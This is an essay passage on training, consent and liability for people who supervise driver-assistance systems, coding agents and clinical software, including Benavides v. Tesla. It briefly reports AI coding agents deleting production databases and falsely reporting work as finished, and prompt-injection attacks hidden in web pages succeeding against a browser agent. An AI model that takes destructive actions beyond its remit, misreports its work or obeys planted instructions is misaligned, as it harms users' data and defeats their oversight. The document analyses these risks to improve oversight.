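Suppose a company is about to give 200 developers early access to a coding agent. On the first day, before any training, it tests each developer on one seeded failure in a sandbox. This gives the company a baseline, which Roberts and Ebadi lacked because their sessions were too short. Without a baseline, the company could credit the training with skill the developers already had.

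The developers then spend an hour on recorded failures. Each sees 20 permission prompts, half of them harmful, including:

- a routine-looking cleanup that also deletes the home directory
- a `terraform destroy` command that now applies to the live system
- a branch deletion that affects the remote server
- an upload of an internal report to a public site

Each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart that looks much the same. Developers approve or refuse each action and give a reason. After a mistake, they read an explanation, try again and then get a harder version. This adapts the method that worked for drivers, but only one small experiment supports that method, and its result may not carry over to shell commands.

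Developers then do two weeks of seeded practice, using the agent on a copy of their own project in the sandbox. The company plants eight failures at unpredictable times, two of each kind: destroying data, leaking data, acting on the wrong system, and reporting work as finished when it isn't. If a developer misses one, the company immediately tells them what would have happened. This is the best-supported part of the plan, because in the life-support experiments, people who had experienced failures caught more of the same kind. But those people were students running a simulation, and they were tested within hours.

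In the third week, developers take a test of 60 new prompts, 20 of them harmful and 40 unusual but harmless. To pass, they must stop at least 18 of the harmful actions and no more than two of the harmless ones. If the prompts are independent and equally difficult, the chance of meeting the first requirement depends on the developer's true catch rate:

| True catch rate on prompts like these | Chance of stopping at least 18 of 20 |
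|---|---|
| 70% | 4% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 95% | 92% |

About a third of developers who really catch 90% would fail, so the company should allow a retake with new prompts, after more practice on whatever the developer missed. But it should limit the number of retakes, because someone who catches 80% and doesn't improve would have about a 50% chance of meeting this requirement within three attempts.

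The pass mark comes from a calculation rather than from evidence that people who pass supervise better at work. A third of the test prompts are harmful, so scores will probably be higher than catch rates in ordinary use. The company should therefore say that the test measures whether developers can recognise these failures when they are looking for them.

The plan also needs a refresher date, the part with the least evidence behind it. Thirty days after access is a reasonable first guess, since some drivers in the month-long studies grew less careful within that time. The company can test this guess by randomly choosing half of the developers for a refresher on day 30 and giving the rest theirs on day 90. Just before the day-90 refresher, it gives everyone in both halves one seeded failure. With 100 people in each half, the comparison would probably detect a rise in the catch rate from 70%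 to 86%, but could easily miss a smaller one. A major upgrade to the agent should also trigger a refresher, because the new version may fail in ways the developers have never seen.

### Does training mainly shift the blame?

A sceptic could object that training mainly lets the company blame the user after an accident by pointing out that they passed the course. The question about responsibility in the Dutch quiz is open to this criticism. It doesn't help drivers notice a failure, but it makes it harder for them to say later that they didn't know they were responsible.

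Training also addresses only part of the problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, considers how users, technical design and organisations each influence automation bias. A driver who can't tell that glare has impaired the car's cameras needs a warning on the screen more than a lesson about glare. A developer looking at an opaque command needs a prompt that shows what it will do. A company that offers a course instead of making these changes is asking customers to use their own time to make up for its design.

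The objection is much weaker against training that includes planted failures and a test, because the results also show where the company's safeguards are inadequate. Suppose trained developers stop 95% of harmful deletions on their own machines during the test, but only 40% of those on a remote server. The company then knows that its users don't reliably protect the server, and can hardly blame the next deletion there on one person's carelessness. It should require a second approval for remote deletions or prevent the agent from making them.

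## Obtaining informed consent

Passing a course shows that users can supervise a product, but not that they agreed to do it knowing what it involved. Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because they also ask people to take risks with things that nobody fully understands yet.

### What valid consent requires

American rules on consent come largely from the *Belmont Report* of 1979, which a national commission wrote. The commission held that consent needs information, comprehension and voluntariness.

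Researchers have to explain the purpose, procedures, risks, benefits and alternatives, and tell people that they can withdraw at any time. The commission suggested giving as much detail as a "reasonable volunteer" would want, knowing that they don't need the procedure and that nobody may fully understand it. Beta testers fit this description well. Nobody needs an unfinished driver-assistance system, so a customer may want to know more about its risks than about those of an ordinary car.

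Researchers must also make sure people have understood, and this duty grows with the risk. The commission thought an oral or written test would sometimes be suitable. Consent is voluntary only if nobody has used threats or excessive rewards to get it, and the commission also warned about pressure from people in authority.

HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), the regulation known as the Common Rule, requires a consent form to begin with the main reasons for and against taking part. If the risk is more than minimal, researchers must explain whether injured participants will get compensation or treatment. People can refuse or leave without losing anything they are otherwise entitled to. The form may not ask them to release the researchers from liability for negligence, which would rule out much of the language in ordinary software terms.

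A product beta usually falls outside these rules. The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, which normally excludes a carmaker testing its own software with its own money. Work also has to aim at generalisable knowledge to count as research, and the carmaker can argue that it only wants to improve one product. The Belmont commission pointed out that a new and untested procedure isn't automatically research. Clinical software is a partial exception, because the US Food and Drug Administration has its own consent rules for trials of medical devices.

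The commission wanted radically new procedures to go through formal research early, and thought that any activity with an element of research should get an ethical review. A company that plants failures to measure how often its users catch them is closer to doing research than one that releases a beta and waits for complaints. The research standard is sensible for such a company even where the law doesn't require it.

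Seeded failures raise a separate consent problem because telling users when to expect one would ruin the test. The Belmont Report allows researchers to withhold information only if the study requires it, any undisclosed risks are minimal, and they debrief participants where appropriate. A company can meet these conditions by telling applicants that it will plant harmless fake failures, keeping the timing secret, and explaining each one afterwards. The radiologists in the breast-screening study agreed to similar terms.

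### What users are told

Owners who joined FSD Beta had to accept a warning of about 110 words, most of which Input reproduces. Tesla told them that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and that they must keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to act immediately, especially around blind corners, at intersections and in narrow places. The warning is frank, but owners need to know how often the system makes mistakes before deciding whether to join, and "may" could mean once a trip or once a decade.

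Anthropic published a failure rate when it announced its Chrome pilot in August 2025. In its tests, attacks that hid instructions for the agent in a web page or email succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new safeguards and 11.2% of the time, or about one in nine, with them. Users can't work out from these figures how likely a successful attack is in a given month, because that also depends on how often attackers try. Anthropic also advised users to keep the agent away from financial, legal and medical sites.

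Anthropic showed a shorter notice to Claude Code users who switched off permission checks in 2025. It warned them that the agent would no longer ask before running potentially dangerous commands, and recommended switching off the checks only in an isolated environment they could easily restore.

| | FSD Beta warning, 2021 | Chrome pilot announcement, 2025 | Claude Code notice, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
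| Known failures | Difficult situations, no rates | Hidden instructions, with rates | Dangerous commands, no rates |
| Expected catch rate | None | None | None |
| User's liability | None | None | User accepts all responsibility |
| Data collected | Footage linked to the car after a safety event | Advice to watch what Claude can see | None |
| Way out | None | User can revoke access to a site | User can exit before starting |

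None of the three gives an expected catch rate. The companies may not have measured one at the time, but then they could have told users that nobody knew how well people do this job.

Tesla's manuals contain more information than the beta warning did. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* gives American drivers ten examples of when they may need to intervene, including construction zones and debris. Tesla says these are "only a fraction" of the possibilities and that the car can swerve suddenly when conditions look normal. In its manual for the Dutch market, Tesla admits that its driver monitoring may fail to warn an inattentive driver. Another page of that manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, gives three ways to switch the system off and recommends practising them away from other road users. This is useful, but without knowing how often each situation requires intervention,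 a driver can't tell whether to worry more about cyclists or motorway merges. Tesla still calls the system an early access feature, years after dropping the screening.

The table's entry on footage comes from a sentence Tesla added in November 2021. Drivers had to agree that after a collision or a serious safety risk, Tesla could collect video from inside and outside the car and link it to that vehicle. Electrek's *Tesla asks Full Self-Driving Beta drivers to accept being recorded* (2021) suggests that Tesla wanted usable evidence in case someone blamed the system for a crash. Such footage could incriminate or clear a driver, but the warning didn't mention either use. Tesla's current *Customer Privacy Notice* lets owners choose whether to share recordings to train its systems, and they can change their choice at any time on the touchscreen. The recordings stay anonymous unless there is a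 collision or an airbag goes off.

Owners could override the car by pressing the brake, but leaving the beta was harder. Some had paid for the package years earlier, and the beta was the only way to get the city driving they had bought. Tesla didn't threaten anyone, so this wasn't coercion in the commission's sense. But an owner who would get nothing for thousands of dollars is in a weaker position than a volunteer who can leave freely, and a refund on request would largely fix that. A developer whose manager wants everyone to use the new agent faces the pressure from authority that the commission warned about. The employer should let staff refuse, or use a more restricted version, without it counting against them.

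### How many people read the terms

Pressing a button to consent is weak evidence that a person has read the terms. In a 2014 study, Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen examined the browsing of about 48,000 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part.

Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join a made-up social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on terms of service that would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and 98% missed clauses including one that required them to give up their first-born child as payment.

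People probably pay more attention to a 110-word warning about crashing their car. But even careful consent procedures leave many people confused. A 2015 review by Nguyen Thanh Tam and colleagues pooled studies of clinical trial participants and estimated that only about two thirds understood the risks and side effects. A company should therefore test whether people understand what they are agreeing to. Tesla's Dutch quiz is the right kind of tool, and drivers who get a question wrong have to retake it. However, neither of its two questions is about how often the car fails.

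People who understand a warning may not obey it, either. Soon after the beta began in 2020, Edmunds noted that people had already posted videos of themselves using it with their hands off the wheel. They may well have read the warning and decided that it was too cautious.

### Names and safety claims

Drivers see a product's name far more often than its warnings. In a 2019 survey by IIHS, the insurers' research body, 48% of people asked about a system called "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it. The figure was 33% or less for each of four other manufacturers' systems. Respondents knew only the systems' names, so the results show what a name suggests to a new user. Owners may learn the system's actual limits.

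Tesla can reply that its owners see repeated warnings and that the system's American name has included "Supervised" since 2024. InsideEVs' *PSA To New Full Self-Driving Testers* accepts that enthusiasts may know exactly what they are agreeing to, but finds that other people still talk casually about "self-driving Teslas". Those people include future buyers and relatives who borrow the car.

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles rejected Tesla's defence and adopted an administrative judge's finding that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla was forced to change its marketing and was "found guilty of false advertising", though "guilty" is too strong because the case concerned Tesla's state licences to make and sell cars and was not a criminal trial.

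The Dutch regulator, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving in April 2026 while telling the public that a car using it "is not self-driving" (Highways News, *Dutch vehicle licensing authority first in EU to approve Tesla FSD*). Germany's transport minister called the name misleading (Schock, *Tesla nennt FSD in Europa jetzt „Assisted Driving“*, 2026). Germany offered to support EU-wide approval if Tesla changed the name and reduced how far above the speed limit drivers could set the car to go (凤凰网, *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*, 2026).

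On 8 October, Tesla began calling the system Tesla Assisted Driving on its European websites. RDW approved the changes on 3 November and says the new name will appear on the car's display, in the manual and in all other information for drivers. The American name stays the same.

A better name will probably help, but it won't be enough. In a 2022 IIHS survey, 53% of people who used General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users. The name "Super Cruise" implies less automation than "Autopilot", but the system allows hands-free driving, and people also learn what to expect from how a system behaves. Tesla could measure the effect of the Dutch renaming by comparing how often its monitoring warns new owners before and after the change, but the comparison would need care because the same update also alters the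 speed settings.

Safety claims can undermine a warning in the same way. Two senators argue in the letter from Senator Markey's office that misleading statistics can encourage drivers to rely too much on FSD. Whether or not the figure is right, a driver who has heard that the car is ten times safer than a human has reason to think the warning is just a legal formality. A company that wants valid consent should hold its executives' public statements to the same standard as its consent form.

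### People who never agreed

Even a driver who gives perfect consent has no authority to consent for other people on the road. A cyclist at the next junction carries some of the risk, was never asked, and can't withdraw except by staying at home. When Tesla's beta began, Tech Brew (2020) reported criticism of the company for testing on public roads with untrained customers. Research rules wouldn't help the cyclist much, because the Common Rule protects research subjects, and someone the car hits probably isn't one.

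The usual reply is that ordinary driving also imposes risks without consent. Learner drivers share the road with people who never agreed to it, and a society that required everyone's permission would have no cars. This is a good argument against always requiring consent, but it doesn't justify every risk. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2003 that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Ordinary driving arguably meets this standard, since most people benefit from roads and the law limits what drivers may do.

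The Common Rule is a useful comparison. It lets a review board waive consent if the risk is no greater than in daily life, the study couldn't practicably go ahead otherwise, and the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare. Nobody could ask every pedestrian for consent, so the case for a waiver depends mostly on whether a car with a supervising customer is more dangerous than an ordinary one. In 2020 there was little public evidence either way. Tesla's later collision figures are some evidence of a net benefit, although they don't adjust for driving conditions.

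An average improvement might still leave some people worse off. Suppose serious crashes in a city fall from 100 to 80 a year, but those that injure cyclists rise from 10 to 15. A cyclist who never uses the system would then have a fair complaint under Hansson's test. Companies should therefore report the effect on pedestrians and cyclists separately.

Regulatory approval can partly stand in for bystanders' consent, because a public authority can refuse on their behalf or demand conditions. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW's original approval let drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, and that the new maximum is 10%. Where the limit is 50 km/h, the highest setting falls from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. A car at 75 km/h carries 86% more energy into a collision than one at 55 km/h. Pedestrians gained from the change without being asked,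 but the first approval had allowed the higher speed, so approval alone doesn't prove that a regulator has weighed their interests well. EU governments may vote on the system on 15 December, according to the *Q&A* (2026) from ETSC, a European road-safety organisation. In the United States, manufacturers don't need approval before selling driver assistance.

Notifying people is a weaker justification. A light on the car might help a cyclist keep away from it, but telling people about a risk doesn't help them much if they can't avoid it.

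The people a coding agent affects can often be asked for their consent. An employer can decide which systems an agent may access, so a developer shouldn't accept a beta's terms on a work computer without the employer's permission. The employer's customers are further removed from that decision. The rental businesses that depended on PocketOS had no say in its use of an agent, but the outage affected them too. A company can notify such customers and let them object, and it should keep an unfinished agent away from their data until it has done so.

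Patients are even easier to ask for consent, except in an emergency. A clinic can tell them that software will suggest treatments, that a clinician will decide, and that they can decline. An informative notice would include evidence for and against the tool. At Penda, this would mean telling patients that clinicians made fewer treatment errors with the tool, but that clinicians using an earlier version often followed its harmful advice.

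### A model disclosure

The following notice is for a coding agent that a company is about to give to 200 developers for six months (110 working days), at 100 actions a day per developer. The numbers are invented. A real company would have to measure them on the version it is releasing, since products with the same name can differ. For example, RDW warns that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable. Before accepting, each developer would answer the question "Out of 30 people like you, how many will probably miss a harmful action?", to which the correct answer is one.

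> This agent is unfinished. It sometimes deletes data, leaks private data, changes the wrong system or reports work as finished when it isn't. When our staff used it for 4 million actions, 40 were harmful. We expect about 22 harmful actions among the 200 of you over six months. In hidden tests, trained developers stopped 70% of harmful actions in time (likely range 64% to 76%). We therefore expect you, as a group, to miss about 7 of the 22, though anything from 2 to 13 is plausible. Your own chance of missing one is about 1 in 30. We will sometimes show you fake failures without warning. They can't damage your files, and we will explain each one afterwards. If you miss a real failure, we will pay up to $20,000 towards repairing the damage, and you keep any legal right to claim more. We record the agent's prompts, your answers and how long you take. We delete these records after 12 months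 and don't show them to your employer. You may connect the agent to a system that holds other people's data only if the system's owner has agreed. You can leave at any time from the settings page, and we will refund the unused months. If we find that the agent fails more often than we say here, we will write to you within two days and ask whether you want to continue.

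## Deciding who is liable for a missed failure

The model notice promises developers up to $20,000 towards repairing the damage from a missed failure. Without such a promise, the law decides who pays. A signed consent form doesn't settle who is liable, because the people harmed may not have signed it.

### Negligence, defects and shared fault

Someone who has been harmed can often sue on two grounds, negligence and product liability. To win a negligence claim, they must show that a person owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused the harm. For example, a driver who looks at a phone instead of the road fails to take reasonable care. In a product liability claim against the maker, they must prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, but under strict liability they don't have to prove that the maker was careless.

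Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in a way the maker could have foreseen. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. If a company relies on users to oversee its AI agent and could have foreseen that they would stop watching, their inattention doesn't automatically excuse the design.

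Several people or companies can each be a legal cause of the same injury. The jury divides the fault among them, and in Florida each generally pays only its own share. If a company is 33% at fault for a loss of $100,000, it pays $33,000. An injured person's own share of the fault also reduces what they can recover, and many states bar the claim altogether if that share is large enough.

### Benavides v. Tesla

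On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot would have held the car to 45 mph, but he was pressing the accelerator, which took it to 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, which struck the two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

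*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts that neither side seriously disputed before trial. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV, but it did not brake or sound a warning. McGee could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which at that speed gave him 11 seconds, far more than the drivers on the Volvo track had. He admitted that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash.

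Autopilot had also locked him out 23 times for inattention in the three months he had owned the car. He often got round this by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again with Autopilot back on. On the final trip he had already had one lockout and was one warning away from a second. Tesla had recorded all of this but had not given him more training or significantly restricted his use of the system.

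McGee would probably have passed Tesla's Dutch quiz. He knew that Autopilot didn't make the car self-driving and that it was his job to react to stop signs. But he also believed that the car would stop for a parked vehicle. The Volvo drivers who crashed had a similar mix of correct knowledge and wrong expectations.

The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective because drivers could use it on roads it was not designed for, because it monitored drivers poorly, and because it failed to respond to obstacles it had detected. Tesla's post-trial *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) replied that McGee alone had caused the crash and that no car in 2019 could have prevented it. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that a car which brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for things that aren't there and cause a rear-end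 collision.

Those are reasonable answers to the complaint about braking, but they are weaker against a proposal by Alan Moore, one of the plaintiffs' experts, to disable the steering assistance for a week after three forced disengagements. Tesla was already counting the disengagements, so this would not have required better sensors. It might not have saved Benavides Leon, though. The experts conceded that McGee could have been reaching for his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without driver assistance.

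In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that the jury valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla's 33% share of that $129 million was $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

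Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The possible outcomes differ enormously:

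| Outcome | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m |
| Punitive damages limited to three times compensation | $42.6m | $127.7m | $170.3m |
| Both reduced as Tesla asked the trial judge | $23m | $23m | $46m |
| No punitive damages | $42.6m | $0 | $42.6m |
| Judgment for Tesla | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The punitive award looks the most vulnerable on appeal. The stronger argument against it comes from Tesla, which says that Florida requires recklessness equivalent to manslaughter and that a state appeals court rejected punitive damages on a nearly identical record in 2025. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury blamed the driver most, but this is not a strong argument, because a company can behave very badly and still cause only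 a third of an accident. The appeal was pending in July 2026, and no decision appears to have followed.

One verdict doesn't show how the next jury will decide. In 2023, Tesla won the first US trial over a death linked to Autopilot. It argued that the driver had been drinking and that there was no evidence Autopilot was on, according to Fortune (2023). Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the Benavides trial, Electrek (2026) reports. It has settled other cases since, including one in September 2026 (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026). Settlements compensate families sooner, but they set no precedent and seldom reveal whether the driver could have prevented the crash.

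### Criminal charges against people who were supervising

A supervisor can also face prosecution. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that the test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. It also found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but had not correctly predicted her path. The board found that Uber had supervised its test drivers poorly and done too little about automation complacency. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, and a few months before the crash it had stopped putting a second person in each car.

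Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. She had plainly neglected her job, but Uber had designed that job and then removed the colleague who might have noticed.

Kevin Aziz Riad is believed to be the first customer charged with a felony in the US over a crash involving partial automation. He was using it in 2019 when his Tesla killed two people in a Los Angeles suburb. He received probation. The wife of one victim thought both he and Tesla deserved harsher consequences, according to The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023).

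In the latest case, a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 and killed Martha Avila, aged 76. NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), states that the driver had turned on Full Self-Driving but overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. On 1 July prosecutors charged the driver, Michael David Butler, with manslaughter, which carries two to 20 years in prison. According to Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash*, the charging document alleges that in the weeks before the crash he had searched online for complaints that the system wasn't aggressive enough. In mid-July he was in jail on a $150,000 bond, with a court date of 10 August (Covering Katy News). No outcome appears to have been published since.

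Marquette Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* identifies only one earlier case of this kind. In the Texas case, Butler allegedly took control from the car and drove it into a house. If that is true, he didn't miss a failure by the car, and the case has little to do with oversight. The Uber case is a much better guide to how criminal law might treat a customer who stops watching.

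### What the terms of coding agents say

For coding agents, the question usually starts with a contract. Anthropic's consumer terms, in their 2025 version, made users responsible for the actions its products took for them and told them not to rely on those actions without checking. OpenAI's terms told users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Both companies limited what a user could recover:

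| | Limit on damages | User paying $20 a month | User paying $200 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Last six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $120 | $1,200 |
| OpenAI | Last 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $240 | $2,400 |

A lost production database can easily cost more than any of these sums. Businesses usually sign separate contracts, which typically set the limit at a year's fees. Vendors often promise to defend these customers against copyright claims, but that promise doesn't cover deleted data.

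Courts in many places won't enforce these limits for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, and consumer law may override them. The limits also don't bind anyone outside the contract, but an outsider who has lost only money or data faces another obstacle, because American courts often refuse product liability claims for purely financial losses. The rental businesses that relied on PocketOS would probably have had to claim under their contracts with PocketOS, which could then have owed them far more than it could recover from its own suppliers.

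No court appears to have decided who pays when a coding agent destroys a user's data. In the best-known dispute, Replit's agent deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's production database in July 2025. The dispute ended informally when the company's chief executive apologised and offered a refund.

The closest ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerns a chatbot that misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$812 and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The ruling and the law rule out blaming the software, but they don't divide responsibility between the vendor and the user who approved the command.

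### Malpractice and decision support

To prove malpractice, which is negligence by a professional, a patient has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of care (what a reasonably competent colleague would have done) and that this caused an injury. Following software's advice is not in itself a defence. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen pointed out in 2019 that this standard gives physicians a reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. A doctor risks liability by following unusual advice that turns out to be wrong, but is usually safe from it when ignoring unusual advice that would have helped.

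US regulation also relies on the clinician. Under a 2016 law, some decision support software isn't a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't review it before sale. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision.
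- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA asks developers to describe their software's data, logic and limitations in plain language. It treats urgent decisions differently because the clinician may not have time for a review. The revision also eased the rules for software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

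The last condition on the list concerns what a clinician can do, but patients depend on the clinician actually doing it. At Penda, clinicians at least partly followed more than half of the harmful recommendations, even though physicians reviewing the notes could tell that those recommendations were harmful. If the FDA's test had included a minimum catch rate, a developer would have had to show that clinicians use the explanation to catch errors.

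Few malpractice cases over AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a scenario in which a patient was harmed after a physician received advice from an AI. Participants judged physicians more favourably if they had accepted advice to provide standard care, but rejecting advice to provide unusual care did not help physicians in the same way.

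Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested a case closer to a missed failure, in which a radiologist overlooks a brain bleed. Without AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient. The share was 50% if an AI had also missed the bleed, a difference that could have been chance, and 73% if the AI had found it. Telling participants how often the AI made mistakes generally made them more lenient towards the radiologist.

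Real jurors hear evidence for days and discuss it, so the percentages won't carry over to a courtroom. But if lawyers and insurers take the pattern seriously, clinicians will learn that overruling the software is risky and agreeing with it is fairly safe. Oversight requires people willing to overrule the software when it is wrong. Fear of being sued may make clinicians worse at catching its errors, though better at acting on its sound warnings.

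### Rules that move the burden to the company

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes the most direct approach by creating a "user-in-charge", a person who could take the controls while an authorised self-driving feature is on. This person generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. A government-authorised company is responsible for the driving instead. If the car asks the user to take over, it must give them time to do so, and the immunity ends when that time is up. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

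The scheme excludes supervised systems. Under the Act, a car isn't driving itself if a person has to monitor it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. A driver using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in Britain would therefore have no immunity, while someone in a car that qualified as self-driving could legally stop watching. The exclusion is sensible because immunity would weaken a supervisor's incentive to pay attention. But it leaves the people with the harder task without immunity, and it gives manufacturers a reason to keep calling a system supervised long after most drivers have stopped supervising it.

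The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of carelessness. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company refuses or the product doesn't meet mandatory safety rules. The court can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

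Under the directive, a manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes an injured person on the ground that someone else was also at fault. In *Benavides*, on the jury's figures, Tesla would have owed the two families the whole $129 million and would then have had to pursue McGee for his share. European courts award far smaller sums, but the rule still matters to a bystander who can otherwise sue only a driver with little money.

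A manufacturer can't escape the directive through its terms of service either, but the directive doesn't cover lost data that the person used for professional purposes. Mike Wolak, who lost every file he owned on one system, might therefore have had a claim for his personal files, while Alexey Grigorev probably couldn't have claimed for his production database.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

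Clinicians will benefit most of the three groups of users, because the Act leaves cars largely to separate vehicle rules and doesn't class an ordinary coding agent as high-risk. The Act also doesn't require overseers to catch any particular share of failures, so a provider could comply with these duties and still have overseers who miss most of them.

### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to blaming users comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can take the blame for a failure despite having had limited control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France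 Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of the Air France crash concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, although the autopilot had disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the speed sensors, and they had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised.

Experiments suggest that people tend to assign blame this way. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) described crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control, and found that participants blamed the human more than the machine when both had made mistakes. In a 2022 study, Niek Beckers and colleagues found that people blamed drivers of partially automated cars even for crashes the drivers couldn't reasonably have avoided, while recognising that the automation had made the crashes harder to avoid.

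The argument only partly fits *Benavides*. McGee had 11 seconds and a clear view, so he had plenty of control, and his 67% share doesn't seem unfair. The jury also considered the system that had let him carry on after 23 lockouts. The argument applies much better to the Volvo drivers who watched the obstacle but waited for the car to act because they had learned to trust it, and to a developer whose prompt shows a single line of text that hides what the command will do.

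### Whether liability makes users attentive

Defenders of user liability reply that people take more care when they have to pay for their carelessness, and that users could be less careful if the company paid for every accident. Tesla similarly argues in its motion that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, and that punishing manufacturers for this will discourage them from adding such features. The Chamber of Commerce calls the result an "innovation tax".

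The reply is convincing for deliberate choices, such as a driver's decision to pick up a phone or a developer's decision to switch off permission checks. The threat of a lawsuit or a prison sentence can plausibly change those decisions. It will do much less for a person who is watching and still doesn't recognise the failure. Many drivers also become careless within weeks, even though the risk of dying in a crash is a stronger incentive than any court can provide.

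Even full liability might not make careful checking worthwhile for developers. Take the earlier example, in which a user sees one harmful action every 1,000 days, and suppose that each one causes $50,000 of damage if missed. The average risk is then $50 a day. If reading every prompt properly raised the user's catch rate from 14% to 50%, it would save $18 a day. But reading 100 prompts for 15 seconds each takes 25 minutes, which costs $25 if the developer's time is worth $60 an hour. Because that is more than the saving, a rational developer would skim even if they had to pay for all the damage.

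For a company with 10,000 such users, 8.6 harmful actions get through each day and cause $430,000 of damage. A classifier that blocked 89% of harmful actions would cut the daily damage to at most $55,000, even if users caught none of the rest. If the company has to pay for the damage, it has a strong financial reason to build one. But if its terms limit each claim to $120, it owes only about $1,000 a day, and its motivation has to come from something else, such as concern for its reputation.

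Liability can also discourage reporting. A developer who may have to pay for a deleted database has a reason to keep quiet about a near miss, and the AI company then loses information it needs to fix the agent. Aviation protects pilots who promptly report certain mistakes, and an AI company could promise similar protection in its terms of service.

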